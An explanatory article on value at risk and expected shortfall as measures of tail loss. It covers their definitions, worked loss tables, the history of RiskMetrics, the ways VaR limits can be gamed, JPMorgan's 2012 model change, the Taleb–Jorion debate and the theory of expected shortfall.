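# Value at risk and expected shortfall as measures of tail loss

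## Loss distributions, tails and the wish for a single number

Value at risk and expected shortfall each express the danger of a large loss as one number. Value at risk (VaR) is a loss that a firm expects to exceed with only a small probability, such as 1%. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over that worst 1% of outcomes. Banks, insurers and their regulators use these figures to set trading limits and to decide how much money a firm must keep in reserve. Both are risk measures, which are rules that turn a range of possible losses into one number.

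### Reading a table of losses

A loss variable is a random number giving the loss over a stated period, such as a day or a year. Losses count as positive, so a gain is a negative loss. Suppose that a trading desk faces five possible outcomes tomorrow, in millions of dollars:

| Loss | Probability | Chance of this loss or a smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (a gain) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
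| 3 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column lists values of the distribution function, which gives, for any amount x, the probability that the loss is at most x. The quantile at level p is the smallest x for which this probability is at least p. For p = 0.95, the first entry in the column that reaches 0.95 is 0.97, next to a loss of 3, so the 95% quantile is $3 million. The 99% quantile is $10 million.

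VaR depends on the confidence level, p, which someone has to choose. *Risk Measurement* (Linsmeier and Pearson, 1996), an early introduction to VaR, works through a contract to buy £10 million for $15 million in three months. In its illustrative figures, the one-day loss has a 5% chance of exceeding about $90,000 and a 2% chance of exceeding $130,000. There is little theoretical basis for choosing between the two. J.P. Morgan's published system used a 5% chance, while the oil company Mobil used 0.3% in its 1997 annual report.

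The average weights each loss by its probability. For the desk in the table, the sum is −1.20 + 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.20 + 0.40 = −0.09, a gain of $90,000, even though the desk loses $40 million one day in a hundred. If the worst loss were $400 million instead, with the same probabilities, the average would be a loss of $3.51 million. The 99% quantile would still be $10 million, because a quantile depends on the probability of larger losses but not on their size.

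### Capital and the demand for one figure

Capital is the part of a firm's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before lenders or depositors do. A firm with assets of 100 and debts of 92 has capital of 8. It can lose 5 and still pay everyone, but if it loses 10, its creditors bear the last 2. Anyone who sets a capital requirement therefore has to decide how large a loss the firm should be able to survive.

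For a long time regulators set this single number by rule of thumb. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) begins with the New York Stock Exchange, which by 1922 required member firms to hold capital equal to 10% of their own trading positions and the money customers owed them. By 1929 the exchange required at least 10% against government and municipal bonds, 30% against other securities that were easy to sell, and 100% against the rest. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission used past returns to set its own percentages, aiming to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses that might arise in the 30 days it would take to wind up a troubled firm. Holton calls this a rudimentary VaR measure described in older language, which seems right because it specifies a loss, a period and a confidence level.

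Regulators also had reason to care about banks because deposit insurance, which stopped most runs, left depositors with no reason to ask whether their bank was sound. Minimum capital requirements replaced some of the pressure that wary depositors had put on banks.

Managers wanted a single figure because their trading desks did not share a unit of risk. A desk might track its delta, which is the change in a position's value when the price behind it moves by one unit, but nobody can add an oil delta to a yen delta. Linsmeier and Pearson picture a manager whose boss has read about other companies' losses on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) and wants to know whether their own company could suffer the same. A list of positions helps only if it is short. A list of sensitivities would bore the boss, and it gives no natural way to combine a bet against the German mark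 with a bet on the Dutch guilder, even though the two almost cancel. A loss distribution for the whole portfolio accounts for such offsets, and a single number taken from it fits in a board paper or an annual report. Linsmeier and Pearson expected that, alongside this number, traders would still watch their detailed sensitivities and senior managers would see stress tests, which work out the losses from specific bad scenarios.

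### How fast a tail falls

The tail of a loss distribution is its far end, the outcomes beyond some high quantile. What matters there is how quickly the probability shrinks as the loss grows. The simplest fat tail is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced to describe wealth and income:

P(loss > x) = x^(−a), for x ≥ 1.

The power a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a fatter tail. With a = 2, the chance of a loss above 10 is 1 in 100 and the chance of a loss above 100 is 1 in 10,000. To see the general pattern, divide the chance of exceeding 10x by the chance of exceeding x:

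(10x)^(−a) / x^(−a) = 10^(−a).

The x cancels. Multiplying the loss by ten cuts the probability by the same factor whether one starts from ten dollars or ten million.

By contrast, the tail of the normal distribution, the bell curve, shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), with x in standard deviations, so each further step outwards reduces the probability by a larger factor than the step before. The table below starts from a loss that has a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded under every model and shows the chance of exceeding multiples of it. The normal model has an average of zero.

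| Size of loss | Normal | Pareto, a = 3 | Pareto, a = 2 | Pareto, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1-in-100 loss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Twice that | about 1 in 610,000 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |
| Ten times that | about 1 in 2 × 10^119 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With about 250 trading days in a year, a desk should expect the tenfold loss about once in 40 years under the Pareto model with a = 2, and never under the normal model. Both models give exactly the same 1-in-100 loss, so a reader who is given only that figure cannot tell which model applies.

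Real losses seldom follow the pure Pareto formula. *A New Extended Pareto Distribution*, a statistics paper of 2026, describes the classical form as too restrictive for many data sets. "Fat-tailed" is therefore used more loosely to mean that the probability of a large loss falls roughly as a power of its size once the loss is big enough. If that power is 1 or less in an unbounded Pareto tail, the average loss is infinite, which is a problem for any measure that relies on averages.

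### Fat-tailed and unbounded are different properties

Losses can have a fat tail even when they have a fixed maximum, and losses with no maximum can have a thin tail, as they do under a normal distribution.

Deaths in epidemics are the standard example, since no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020, each with more than 1,000 estimated deaths. The average toll was 4.9 million, more than sixty times the median of 76,000. The 99% quantile was 137.5 million, although with only 72 events that figure depends on the one or two worst. They conclude that nobody should compare such a risk with falls from ladders, where the tail is thin and last year's total is a decent guide to next year's.

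World population in 2020 was 7.7 billion, and no epidemic on their list killed anywhere near that many people. Over the range that history covers, a tail with such a distant ceiling looks just like one with no ceiling. For example, if a Pareto loss with a = 1 cannot exceed 10,000 and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the chance of exceeding 100 drops from 1% to 0.99%. No realistic sample would reveal this difference, which becomes large only near the ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb had already made this argument about war in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), using 565 armed conflicts.

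The ceiling guarantees that the true average is finite, but the average is still hard to estimate. Cirillo and Taleb use a mathematical transformation to build the ceiling into their estimate. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, calls the transformation ad hoc and unphysical, and argues that the real problem is a shortage of data, because the rival models differ in a part of the tail where hardly anything has been observed. Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate supports Corral's point about the shortage. It uses the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people and gives a tail index of roughly 0.6, with a range of about 0.4 to 1.7 at two standard errors either way. Far out in the tail, but well short of the ceiling, an index of 0.4 means that an epidemic that has passed some large toll has about a 40% chance of passing ten times that toll, compared with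 2% for an index of 1.7.

### The 4:15 report

The one-number report that made VaR famous came out of a firm-wide system that J.P. Morgan built in the late 1980s. According to Holton, the trading units e-mailed in the sensitivities of their positions to several hundred market prices and rates each day. The bank combined these with a table of how those prices and rates had varied together in the past to calculate the standard deviation of the whole portfolio's value. It then assumed that this value followed a normal distribution and used that to calculate a one-day loss at the 95% level. This assumption matters because very large losses are extremely rare under a normal distribution.

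From 1990, the figure went into a report with the day's profits and losses for the 4:15 PM Treasury meeting in New York, and then to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. Nocera (2009) explains why Weatherstone needed the figure in *Risk Mismanagement*, a *New York Times Magazine* article on VaR and the financial crisis. Weatherstone had run the foreign-exchange desk and knew risk well, but as chairman he could not tell whether the risk in the bank's shares offset the risk in its bonds or added to it.

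In 1993, Till Guldimann, one of the architects of J.P. Morgan's risk system, had it demonstrated at the bank's annual research conference, and clients asked to buy or lease it. The bank did not sell software, so Guldimann proposed giving the method away, and in October 1994 the bank released it as RiskMetrics. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes the package as a fifty-page technical document and a free data set on the volatility and correlation of roughly twenty markets. Holton does not regard it as a technical breakthrough. About 30% of the 80 derivatives dealers in a 1993 survey were already using VaR to support their trading limits. RiskMetrics brought the idea to a wider audience, which was receptive because Orange County in California and several companies announced large losses on derivatives and borrowed money in 1994. By 1998, international rules let banks base part of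 their required capital on their own VaR models.

By 1999, J.P. Morgan's risk team had become a separate company, RiskMetrics Group. Its guide for practitioners, *Risk Management* (1999), calls VaR a common language for talking about risk inside a firm and with regulators and shareholders. It also reports that the field was moving away from the single number, towards "a broader Picture of Risk".

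### The edge or the average

Most boards and regulators still wanted a headline figure, but there was disagreement over which one to use. Nocera illustrates the complaint against VaR with a portfolio whose weekly VaR is $50 million at the 99% level. In the remaining 1% of weeks, the firm might lose $51 million, or it might lose billions and close, and the VaR is the same in both cases. Expected shortfall was the leading alternative. Mitra (2009) explains in *Risk Measures in Quantitative Finance* that it assesses how bad losses can get once they pass the VaR level.

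A columnist for the trade magazine *Risk* called the switch from value at risk to expected shortfall in bank capital rules "wrongheaded and potentially dangerous". The columnist wrote for the magazine for more than 16 years, and the pieces are listed in *Risk Magazine Articles*.

In the trading desk's table, a 97% cutoff puts the edge of the tail at a loss of $3 million. Beyond it lie a 2% chance of losing $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $40 million, for an average tail loss of $20 million. A board that sees only the $3 million figure would not know that a $40 million loss is possible. But two-thirds of the $20 million average comes from the $40 million loss, and the desk has had fewer chances to observe the size of that loss than of any other in the table.

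## Value at risk: the edge of the tail

The $3 million at the edge of the trading desk's tail is the desk's VaR at the 97% level. For any loss L and confidence level p, the definition is

VaR_p(L) = inf{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ p}.

Here "inf" means the smallest amount x that meets the condition in the braces, so the formula gives the quantile at level p. VaR is therefore the smallest loss in the worst 1−p of cases.

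With a continuous distribution such as the normal, the chance of a loss above VaR is exactly 1−p. The chance can be smaller when a specific loss amount has a positive probability. The desk's 95% VaR is also $3 million, but its chance of losing more than that is 3% rather than 5%.

A VaR figure means little without its period. *Value at Risk (A)*, a Columbia Business School teaching note (Glasserman, 1999), lists some of the choices firms made in the 1990s. Chase reported the loss it expected to exceed on one trading day in 100. Goldman Sachs used the one-day loss it expected to exceed once a year, a chance of 1 in 250. A common regulatory definition used the two-week loss with a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded, or about once in four years.

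### Why VaR is not a worst case

Some well-known definitions of VaR can be misread as describing a ceiling on losses if the reader overlooks the confidence level. J.P. Morgan's 1996 technical document for RiskMetrics described VaR as a measure of the "maximum potential change in value" of a portfolio. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, called it the "expected worst loss" over a given period at a given confidence level.

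Losses above VaR should happen regularly. If a one-day 99% VaR is accurate, a firm should lose more than that on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. If daily results are independent, the chance of at least one such day in the year is about 92%. The Goldman Sachs report that Glasserman quotes described the firm's VaR as "a regularly occurring event with which we should be comfortable", and explicitly not as a worst case.

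### Three ways to compute it

Nobody knows the true distribution of tomorrow's losses, so a firm has to estimate it. In *The Layperson's Introduction to Value at Risk*, Schachter (1997) sorts the methods into historical simulation, parametric formulas and Monte Carlo simulation.

In historical simulation, an analyst applies the market moves from each of the last 500 trading days to today's portfolio and records the 500 resulting gains and losses. The 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss, because 495 of the 500 results are no worse than that. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it includes only market moves that occurred in those 500 days.

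The parametric method fits a formula instead. If the portfolio's gains and losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, VaR is the standard deviation times a fixed number: 1.65 at the 95% level and 2.33 at the 99% level. Suppose that two positions have standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million, with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the two together, in millions, is

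√(3² + 4² + 2 × ρ × 3 × 4).

If the positions are uncorrelated, the portfolio's standard deviation is $5 million and its 95% VaR is $8.25 million. If they always move together, the standard deviation is $7 million and the VaR is $11.55 million. J.P. Morgan's early system gave credit for offsetting positions in this way.

Glasserman considers the normal assumption reasonable, if imperfect, for shares and currencies, but "altogether unpalatable" for options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. An option that pays out only if a share price falls by 30% hardly changes in value on an ordinary day, so a formula that relies on its current sensitivity to the share price will show almost no risk for a trader who has sold it. J.P. Morgan itself warned from the start that RiskMetrics did not suit portfolios with options.

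In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of random market moves from a distribution the analyst has chosen and revalues the portfolio for each one. The analyst then reads the VaR from the sorted results, as in historical simulation. The method works for portfolios that contain options, and the chosen distribution can have fat tails. More draws reduce the random error in the simulation but don't correct a badly chosen distribution.

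The textbook *Value-at-Risk* traces this three-way division to Guldimann's 1995 edition of the RiskMetrics document. The textbook's author came to think the division was a flawed way to explain the subject. All three methods need a description of how markets might move and a way to calculate how those moves would affect the portfolio, and a firm can combine the description from one method with the calculation from another.

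### Two positions with the same VaR

Even a perfect estimate of VaR leaves out the size of the losses beyond it. Take two positions, A and B, with these losses over the next day:

| Probability | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | $1 million | $1 million |
| 0.5% | $2 million | $2 billion |

For both positions, the probability of losing nothing is 0.965, which is below 0.99, and the probability of losing $1 million or less is 0.995, which is above it. The 99% VaR is therefore $1 million for both, but the average loss is $40,000 for A and $10.03 million for B.

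A higher confidence level would separate them only if it were high enough. The two VaRs are still equal at 99.5%, but at 99.6% they are $2 million and $2 billion. Raising the level by a tenth of a percentage point therefore makes B look ruinous instead of trivial. Whatever level a firm chooses, there is a similar pair that VaR can't separate, because the large loss lies just beyond that level.

Historical simulation might not reveal the difference at any level. If the days are independent, a 250-day record has about a 29% chance of containing no 0.5% event, in which case the two positions would have identical histories.

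### What a VaR limit rewards

A trader who holds A can turn it into B by selling an insurance policy that pays $1.998 billion if the 0.5% event happens. A premium equal to the expected payout would be $9.99 million. The trader keeps the premium whatever happens, so the 99% VaR drops from a loss of $1 million to a gain of $8.99 million. A manager who watches only VaR would think the position had become safer, and would think it safer still if the trader sold twice as much insurance.

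Only the probability of a payout limits the trader. The 0.5% event uses up half of the 1% that a 99% VaR leaves out, so the trader can insure other rare events as long as their combined probability is no more than the remaining 0.5%. If several desks each use up their own 1%, the firm's VaR can exceed the sum of the desks' VaRs, so VaR is not subadditive.

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), worked out what a rational investor would do under a VaR limit. The investor wants to maximise the expected utility of wealth at a future date, where each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The limit requires wealth on that date to be above a set floor with probability at least 1−α, where α might be 1%. The investor can buy protection against any state of the economy. Protection against the worst slumps costs the most relative to their probability, because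 money is scarcest then.

The best plan under these conditions treats three groups of outcomes differently. In good states, the investor behaves like someone with no limit. In moderately bad states, the investor has bought just enough protection to end up exactly at the floor. In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor has no protection, because the limit permits losses there and those states are the most expensive to insure. Protection for the moderately bad states has used up part of the budget, so in the worst states the investor ends up poorer than someone who had no VaR limit.

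Basak and Shapiro show that this plan is equivalent to buying full insurance at the floor and selling options that pay out only in the worst states. Their investor therefore makes much the same trade as the holder of position A, but without intending to deceive a manager.

In the numerical examples, losses in the worst states are only 1% to 10% larger under a VaR limit than with no limit. The article's claim that losses can be two to ten times as large comes from comparing the VaR limit with a rule that caps the expected size of losses instead of their probability. For example, an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and a 5% VaR limit has nearly double the worst-state losses of an investor under an expected-loss cap of 1% of initial wealth.

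The limit also affects trading before the final date. When the market has fallen and wealth is close to the point where the investor would give up on the floor, the investor buys more shares than someone with no limit would. A recovery would bring wealth back to the floor, and the VaR limit does not restrict how much further wealth can drop if the market keeps falling.

Basak and Shapiro then put VaR-limited investors into a model of the whole market, and found that they made share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. They suggested that this might help explain the turmoil of August 1998, when several banks and hedge funds took large losses. Jorion disagreed that capital charges tied to VaR had caused it, as Risk.net reported in *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic*. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based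 risk management on asset prices*, built on the same framework but found that VaR users tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden jumps in prices, and finds that they push the investor towards full insurance, which eases the problem.

The claim about market volatility is thus a weak objection to VaR. The incentive to leave the worst states uninsured is harder to dismiss because it arises directly from limiting the probability of a loss, although its strength varies by model.

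### JPMorgan changes its model

A firm can also lower its VaR without changing its positions, by changing how it calculates VaR. JPMorgan Chase did this in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, ran a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the episode in its 2013 report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

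In January 2012 the office's growing risk pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, and its VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. With the breach gone, the traders kept adding to the portfolio. The net face value of its contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

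In April the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it returned to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, which staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, and a lower volatility gives a lower VaR.

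Even the old model would not have indicated a loss of $6.2 billion, because the bank's VaR was a one-day figure at the 95% level and the losses built up over months in positions too large to sell quickly. But in January, before most of the growth in the portfolio, the old model did show that the office was taking more risk than the bank allowed. This was a useful warning, and the bank responded to it by replacing the model.

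### Jorion, Taleb and the defence of VaR

Long before this, Philippe Jorion, a finance professor, and Nassim Taleb, then an options trader, had argued over whether banks should use VaR at all. In *Against Value-at-Risk*, Taleb (1997) accepts that he and Jorion agreed on many core points. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted banks to suspend it as "potentially dangerous malpractice".

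Taleb's main evidence was that markets had repeatedly moved by between 7 and 30 standard deviations since 1985. Under a normal distribution, a daily loss of 7 standard deviations should occur about once in three billion years, so the sensible conclusion is that the model is wrong. He also predicted that banks would use VaR as an alibi after a disaster, telling shareholders and taxpayers that they had done their due diligence and that nobody could have foreseen the loss. He preferred to state what the firm would lose if particular prices reached particular levels, without attaching probabilities.

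Huge market moves are decisive evidence against the normal distribution, but weaker evidence against VaR. A 95% or 99% VaR depends on the edge of the tail, where assuming the wrong distribution causes less error than it does further out. The table below gives VaR, as a multiple of the standard deviation, for the normal distribution and a common fat-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with a tail index of 3. Both distributions have the same standard deviation.

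| Confidence level | Normal | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.62 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 5.90 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 12.82 |

A bank that wrongly assumed a normal distribution would understate its VaR by about 11% at the 99% level and overstate it at the 95% level. The error becomes serious only at levels well beyond those most banks used for daily reports.

This comparison assumes a known standard deviation. Taleb's better argument is that the standard deviation is not known, because volatility changes sharply and unpredictably. The problem grows with the number of securities. Taleb had seen portfolios of 75 securities move by 7 or more standard deviations even in quiet markets, which suggests that the estimates of how those securities moved together were badly wrong. Jorion had already acknowledged in 1996 that VaR figures contain sampling error and proposed ways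 to reduce it, but he still called VaR indispensable.

They also disagreed about Orange County, which had lost heavily on borrowed money. Defenders of VaR argued that it would have exposed the danger. Taleb replied that a clerk with an abacus could have done that, because a fund that has borrowed up to ten times its own money will go bankrupt if its investments fall by 10%. His argument works for Orange County, but a borrowing ratio does not help much with a bank that holds thousands of positions, some of which offset each other. Taleb's list of scenarios shows what a particular event would cost, but without probabilities a manager cannot use it to compare the everyday risk of two desks.

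VaR does allow that comparison if the desks use the same period and confidence level. It is also easy to explain and to check. A firm can count the days on which it lost more than its VaR and see whether there were too many. Outsiders could use it too. GlobalCapital's *VAR* describes US disclosure rules, adopted in January 1997, that required financial firms and large public companies to report figures on their market risk and permitted VaR as one of the forms.

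Not all users expected VaR to cover disasters. In its 1998 annual report, Chase assigned VaR to "an everyday environment" and used stress tests for abnormal markets. Someone who follows that practice would discover the $2 billion loss on position B if they thought to include the event that causes it in their stress tests.

VaR has a mathematical advantage as well, which is that it exists for every loss distribution. As x increases, the probability that the loss is at most x rises towards 1, so it must reach any p below 1 at some finite amount. For the Pareto distribution, setting x^(−a) equal to 1−p gives

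VaR_p = (1−p)^(−1/a).

With a = 2, the 99% VaR is 10. With a = 1, it is 100, even though the average loss is infinite.

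## Expected shortfall: the average inside the tail

Expected shortfall counts the losses that VaR leaves out. It is the average of the VaRs at every level from p up to 1:

ES_p(L) = (1/(1−p)) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, taken from u = p to u = 1.

Positions A and B both have a 99% VaR of $1 million. For A, VaR_u is $1 million at levels between 99% and 99.5% and $2 million above 99.5%. Each amount covers half of the range from 99% to 100%, so the 99% ES is $1.5 million. B has the same VaR as A up to 99.5% but a VaR of $2 billion above it, so its 99% ES is $1.0005 billion.

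Anyone with a list of simulated results can estimate ES by sorting them and averaging the worst. With 1,000 results and a 99% level, that means averaging the ten worst. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) build up the measure this way in *Expected Shortfall*. They thought this average was a more natural measure to ask for than VaR, and found it strange that the financial industry mostly asked for VaR.

### When losses come in jumps

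ES is often defined as the average loss when the loss is at least VaR. This is correct for a continuous distribution, because such losses make up exactly 1−p of all outcomes. It can fail when a single loss amount has a positive probability, so that the distribution function jumps at that amount. Such jumps are common in practice. A loan either defaults or doesn't, and the distribution function of any finite list of simulated results rises only in jumps.

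Position A has a 3.5% chance of losing $1 million or more. Those losses average $1.14 million, but they include more than the worst 1% of outcomes. Excluding the $1 million losses raises the average to $2 million, but leaves only the worst 0.5%.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare the rival definitions and recommend one with a correction for the surplus probability. In the notation used here, it is

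ES_p = [E(L × 1{L ≥ VaR_p}) − VaR_p × (P(L ≥ VaR_p) − (1−p))] / (1−p).

The term 1{L ≥ VaR_p} equals 1 when the loss is at least VaR and 0 otherwise, so the first expectation sums all losses of at least VaR, each multiplied by its probability. For B this sum is $10.03 million. It covers outcomes with a total probability of 3.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points more than the 1% tail. The excess is all at the VaR of $1 million, so the correction subtracts 2.5% of $1 million, or $25,000. Dividing the remaining $10.005 million by 1% gives $1,000.5 million, the same answer as the average of the VaRs.

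The next table shows what happens to position B as the confidence level rises, in millions of dollars.

| Confidence level | VaR | Average of losses at or above VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 287 | 334 |
| 98% | 1 | 287 | 501 |
| 99% | 1 | 287 | 1,000.5 |
| 99.5% | 1 | 287 | 2,000 |
| 99.6% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The uncorrected average stays at $287 million and then jumps to $2 billion at the same confidence level as VaR, while ES rises to $2 billion gradually. Acerbi and Tasche prove that, for any loss distribution, a small change in the confidence level never makes ES jump. They also show that the uncorrected average can be higher for two risky bonds held together than the sum of their separate averages, which cannot happen with ES.

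### One measure, several names

The uncorrected average is called the tail conditional expectation. According to Acerbi and Tasche, Georg Pflug proved important properties of ES in 2000 but mistook it for the tail conditional expectation. They credit the first explicit formula for ES to Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is another name for ES that comes from work on choosing portfolios. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the two definitions always agree, but they avoid the word "conditional" because it suggests an average over the cases in which some event happens. For position A, no event of the form "the loss is at least x" has a probability of exactly 1%, so ES has to include only part of the 3% chance of losing $1 million. The abstract of a talk, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, describes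 this as splitting the atom of probability at VaR.

Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist make the same point in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, where they describe CVaR as, in general, a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. For A the weights are equal, so the ES of $1.5 million is halfway between the VaR of $1 million and the larger loss of $2 million.

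Han et al. (2023) also give TVaR (tail VaR) and AVaR (average VaR) as names for ES. "Tail VaR" is ambiguous because some writers use it for the tail conditional expectation. "Mean excess loss" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the whole loss or only to the part above VaR.

### A formula that a computer can minimise

A fund manager may want to find the portfolio with the lowest ES among all those that meet some target return. The definition is awkward for this purpose, because each candidate portfolio has its own VaR and its own set of worst cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way round the difficulty:

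ES_p(L) = the minimum over s of { s + E[(L − s)⁺] / (1−p) }.

Here (L − s)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds s, or zero if it doesn't. One way to read the formula is as the expected cost of setting aside s dollars in advance and paying a penalty on any loss beyond that. At the 99% level, the penalty is $100 for each dollar of excess. Setting aside one more dollar costs $1 and saves, on average, $100 times the probability that the loss exceeds s. This is worthwhile as long as that probability is above 1%, so the best s is VaR, and the expected total cost there is ES.

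For position A, setting nothing aside gives a total of 100 × $40,000, or $4 million. Setting aside $1 million leaves a 0.5% chance of a further $1 million loss, so the total is $1 million + 100 × $5,000, or $1.5 million. Setting aside $2 million leaves no excess loss, and the total is $2 million. The lowest total, $1.5 million, is the ES of position A, and the $1 million set aside to reach it is the VaR.

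A computer can therefore search for the best portfolio and the best s at the same time, without first working out which cases are the worst. Suppose that an analyst has 10,000 equally likely scenarios and knows how much each available investment would gain or lose in each one. The portfolio's loss in scenario j is then a simple weighted sum of the amounts held. The analyst adds a variable z_j for the excess loss in each scenario and asks the computer to minimise

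s + (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_10,000) / 100,

where each z_j must be at least zero and at least the loss in scenario j minus s. The 100 is 1% of the number of scenarios. Because the computer is minimising, it pushes each z_j down to the larger of those two limits, which is exactly the excess loss.

Everything in this problem is a sum of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is a linear programme, which standard software can solve with many thousands of variables. The problem stays linear even if the portfolio contains options, because the analyst has already valued them in each scenario. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to loss distributions with jumps.

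Minimising VaR is much harder. It amounts to choosing which 100 of the 10,000 scenarios to ignore, and the number of possible choices is enormous. A search that proceeds by small improvements can stop at a portfolio that is better than similar ones but far from the best. ES has no such false minima. Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out that a portfolio with a low CVaR must have a low VaR, since CVaR is never less than VaR.

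### How far ES exceeds VaR in a fat tail

For the Pareto distribution, VaR_u is (1−u)^(−1/a). Writing v for 1−u, the average of the VaRs is

ES_p = (1/(1−p)) × ∫ v^(−1/a) dv, taken from v = 0 to v = 1−p.

If a is greater than 1, the integral equals (1−p)^(1−1/a) × a/(a−1). Dividing by 1−p gives

ES_p = (1−p)^(−1/a) × a/(a−1) = VaR_p × a/(a−1).

When losses have a power-law tail, the ratio of ES to VaR depends only on the tail index and is the same at every confidence level. Under a normal distribution with a mean of zero, ES is 15% above VaR at the 99% level and 9% above it at the 99.9% level, and the percentage gap keeps shrinking as the confidence level rises.

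The last column of this table shows how much of the 99% ES comes from the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes, which are the worst tenth of the tail.

| Tail index a | 99% VaR | 99% ES | ES/VaR | Share of ES from the worst 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 32% |
| 1.1 | 65.8 | 724 | 11 | 81% |

With a tail index of 3, ES adds fairly little to VaR. With an index of 1.1, ES is eleven times VaR, and four-fifths of it comes from losses so large that a daily record would contain one about every four years. The ratio is also very sensitive to the index at this level. It falls from 11 to 6 if the true index is 1.2 instead of 1.1, and few data sets are good enough to tell those two values apart. When the index a is 1 or less, the integral diverges and ES is infinite.

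### What the average hides

ES depends on the size of the losses in the tail, but only through their average. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion and a 0.001% chance of losing $1 trillion all have a 99% ES of $1 billion, if there are no other losses. A bank with $5 billion of capital would survive the $1 billion loss, but either of the larger losses would bankrupt it. ES gives every dollar lost in the tail the same weight, including the one that bankrupts the firm.

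*Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) gives a less extreme example with two normally distributed losses. The first has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, and the second has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a 99% ES of about 1.33, but the second has much larger losses far out in the tail. Its 99.75% ES is about 1.55, compared with 1.39 for the first.

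They propose checking ES at several levels. The regulator sets an allowance for each level, and the firm's risk is the largest amount by which its ES exceeds the allowance at any level. In the example, allowances of zero at 99% and 0.1 at 99.75% leave the risk of the steadier loss at 1.33 and raise the risk of the other to 1.45.

Burzoni and colleagues also tried a version with 95% and 99% levels on daily data for two US share indices, the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ Composite, from 1999 to June 2020. It matched the ordinary 95% ES most of the time but was visibly higher around the crises of 2000, 2008 and early 2020. The user has to choose the allowances, and the method can't distinguish between losses that have the same ES at every level it checks.

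### Surpluses that offset defaults

A different kind of problem arises when a regulator uses ES to decide whether a firm has enough capital. The loss is then the firm's debts minus its assets, and the firm passes if the ES of this loss is zero or less. The test is meant to protect the firm's creditors, who bear the shortfall if its assets are worth less than its debts. Any surplus belongs to the owners.

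Koch-Medina and Munari (2016), in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, argue that such a test need not protect creditors much better than one based on VaR. The reason is clearest in a formula from Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić (2015), in *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage*. They split ES into a part that comes from defaults and a part that comes from surpluses. If a firm's chance of default is below 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes must include some in which it is solvent, and the surpluses in those outcomes cancel out some of the defaults. Here are two such firms:

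| | Cautious firm | Bold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 0.5% of outcomes | $100 million short | $1 billion short |
| All other outcomes | $100 million surplus | $1 billion surplus |
| 99% ES | 0 | 0 |

Both firms pass the test, but creditors of the bold firm lose ten times as much when it defaults. The larger surplus that offset their loss in the calculation goes to the owners.

ES still restrains the bold firm somewhat. If its surplus were only $100 million, its ES would be $450 million and it would fail the ES test. It would still pass a 99% VaR test, because its chance of default is below 1%. Koch-Medina and Munari conclude only that regulators should use ES cautiously. They also find that a firm's wish to protect its future profits may not be enough to stop it from taking excessive risks.

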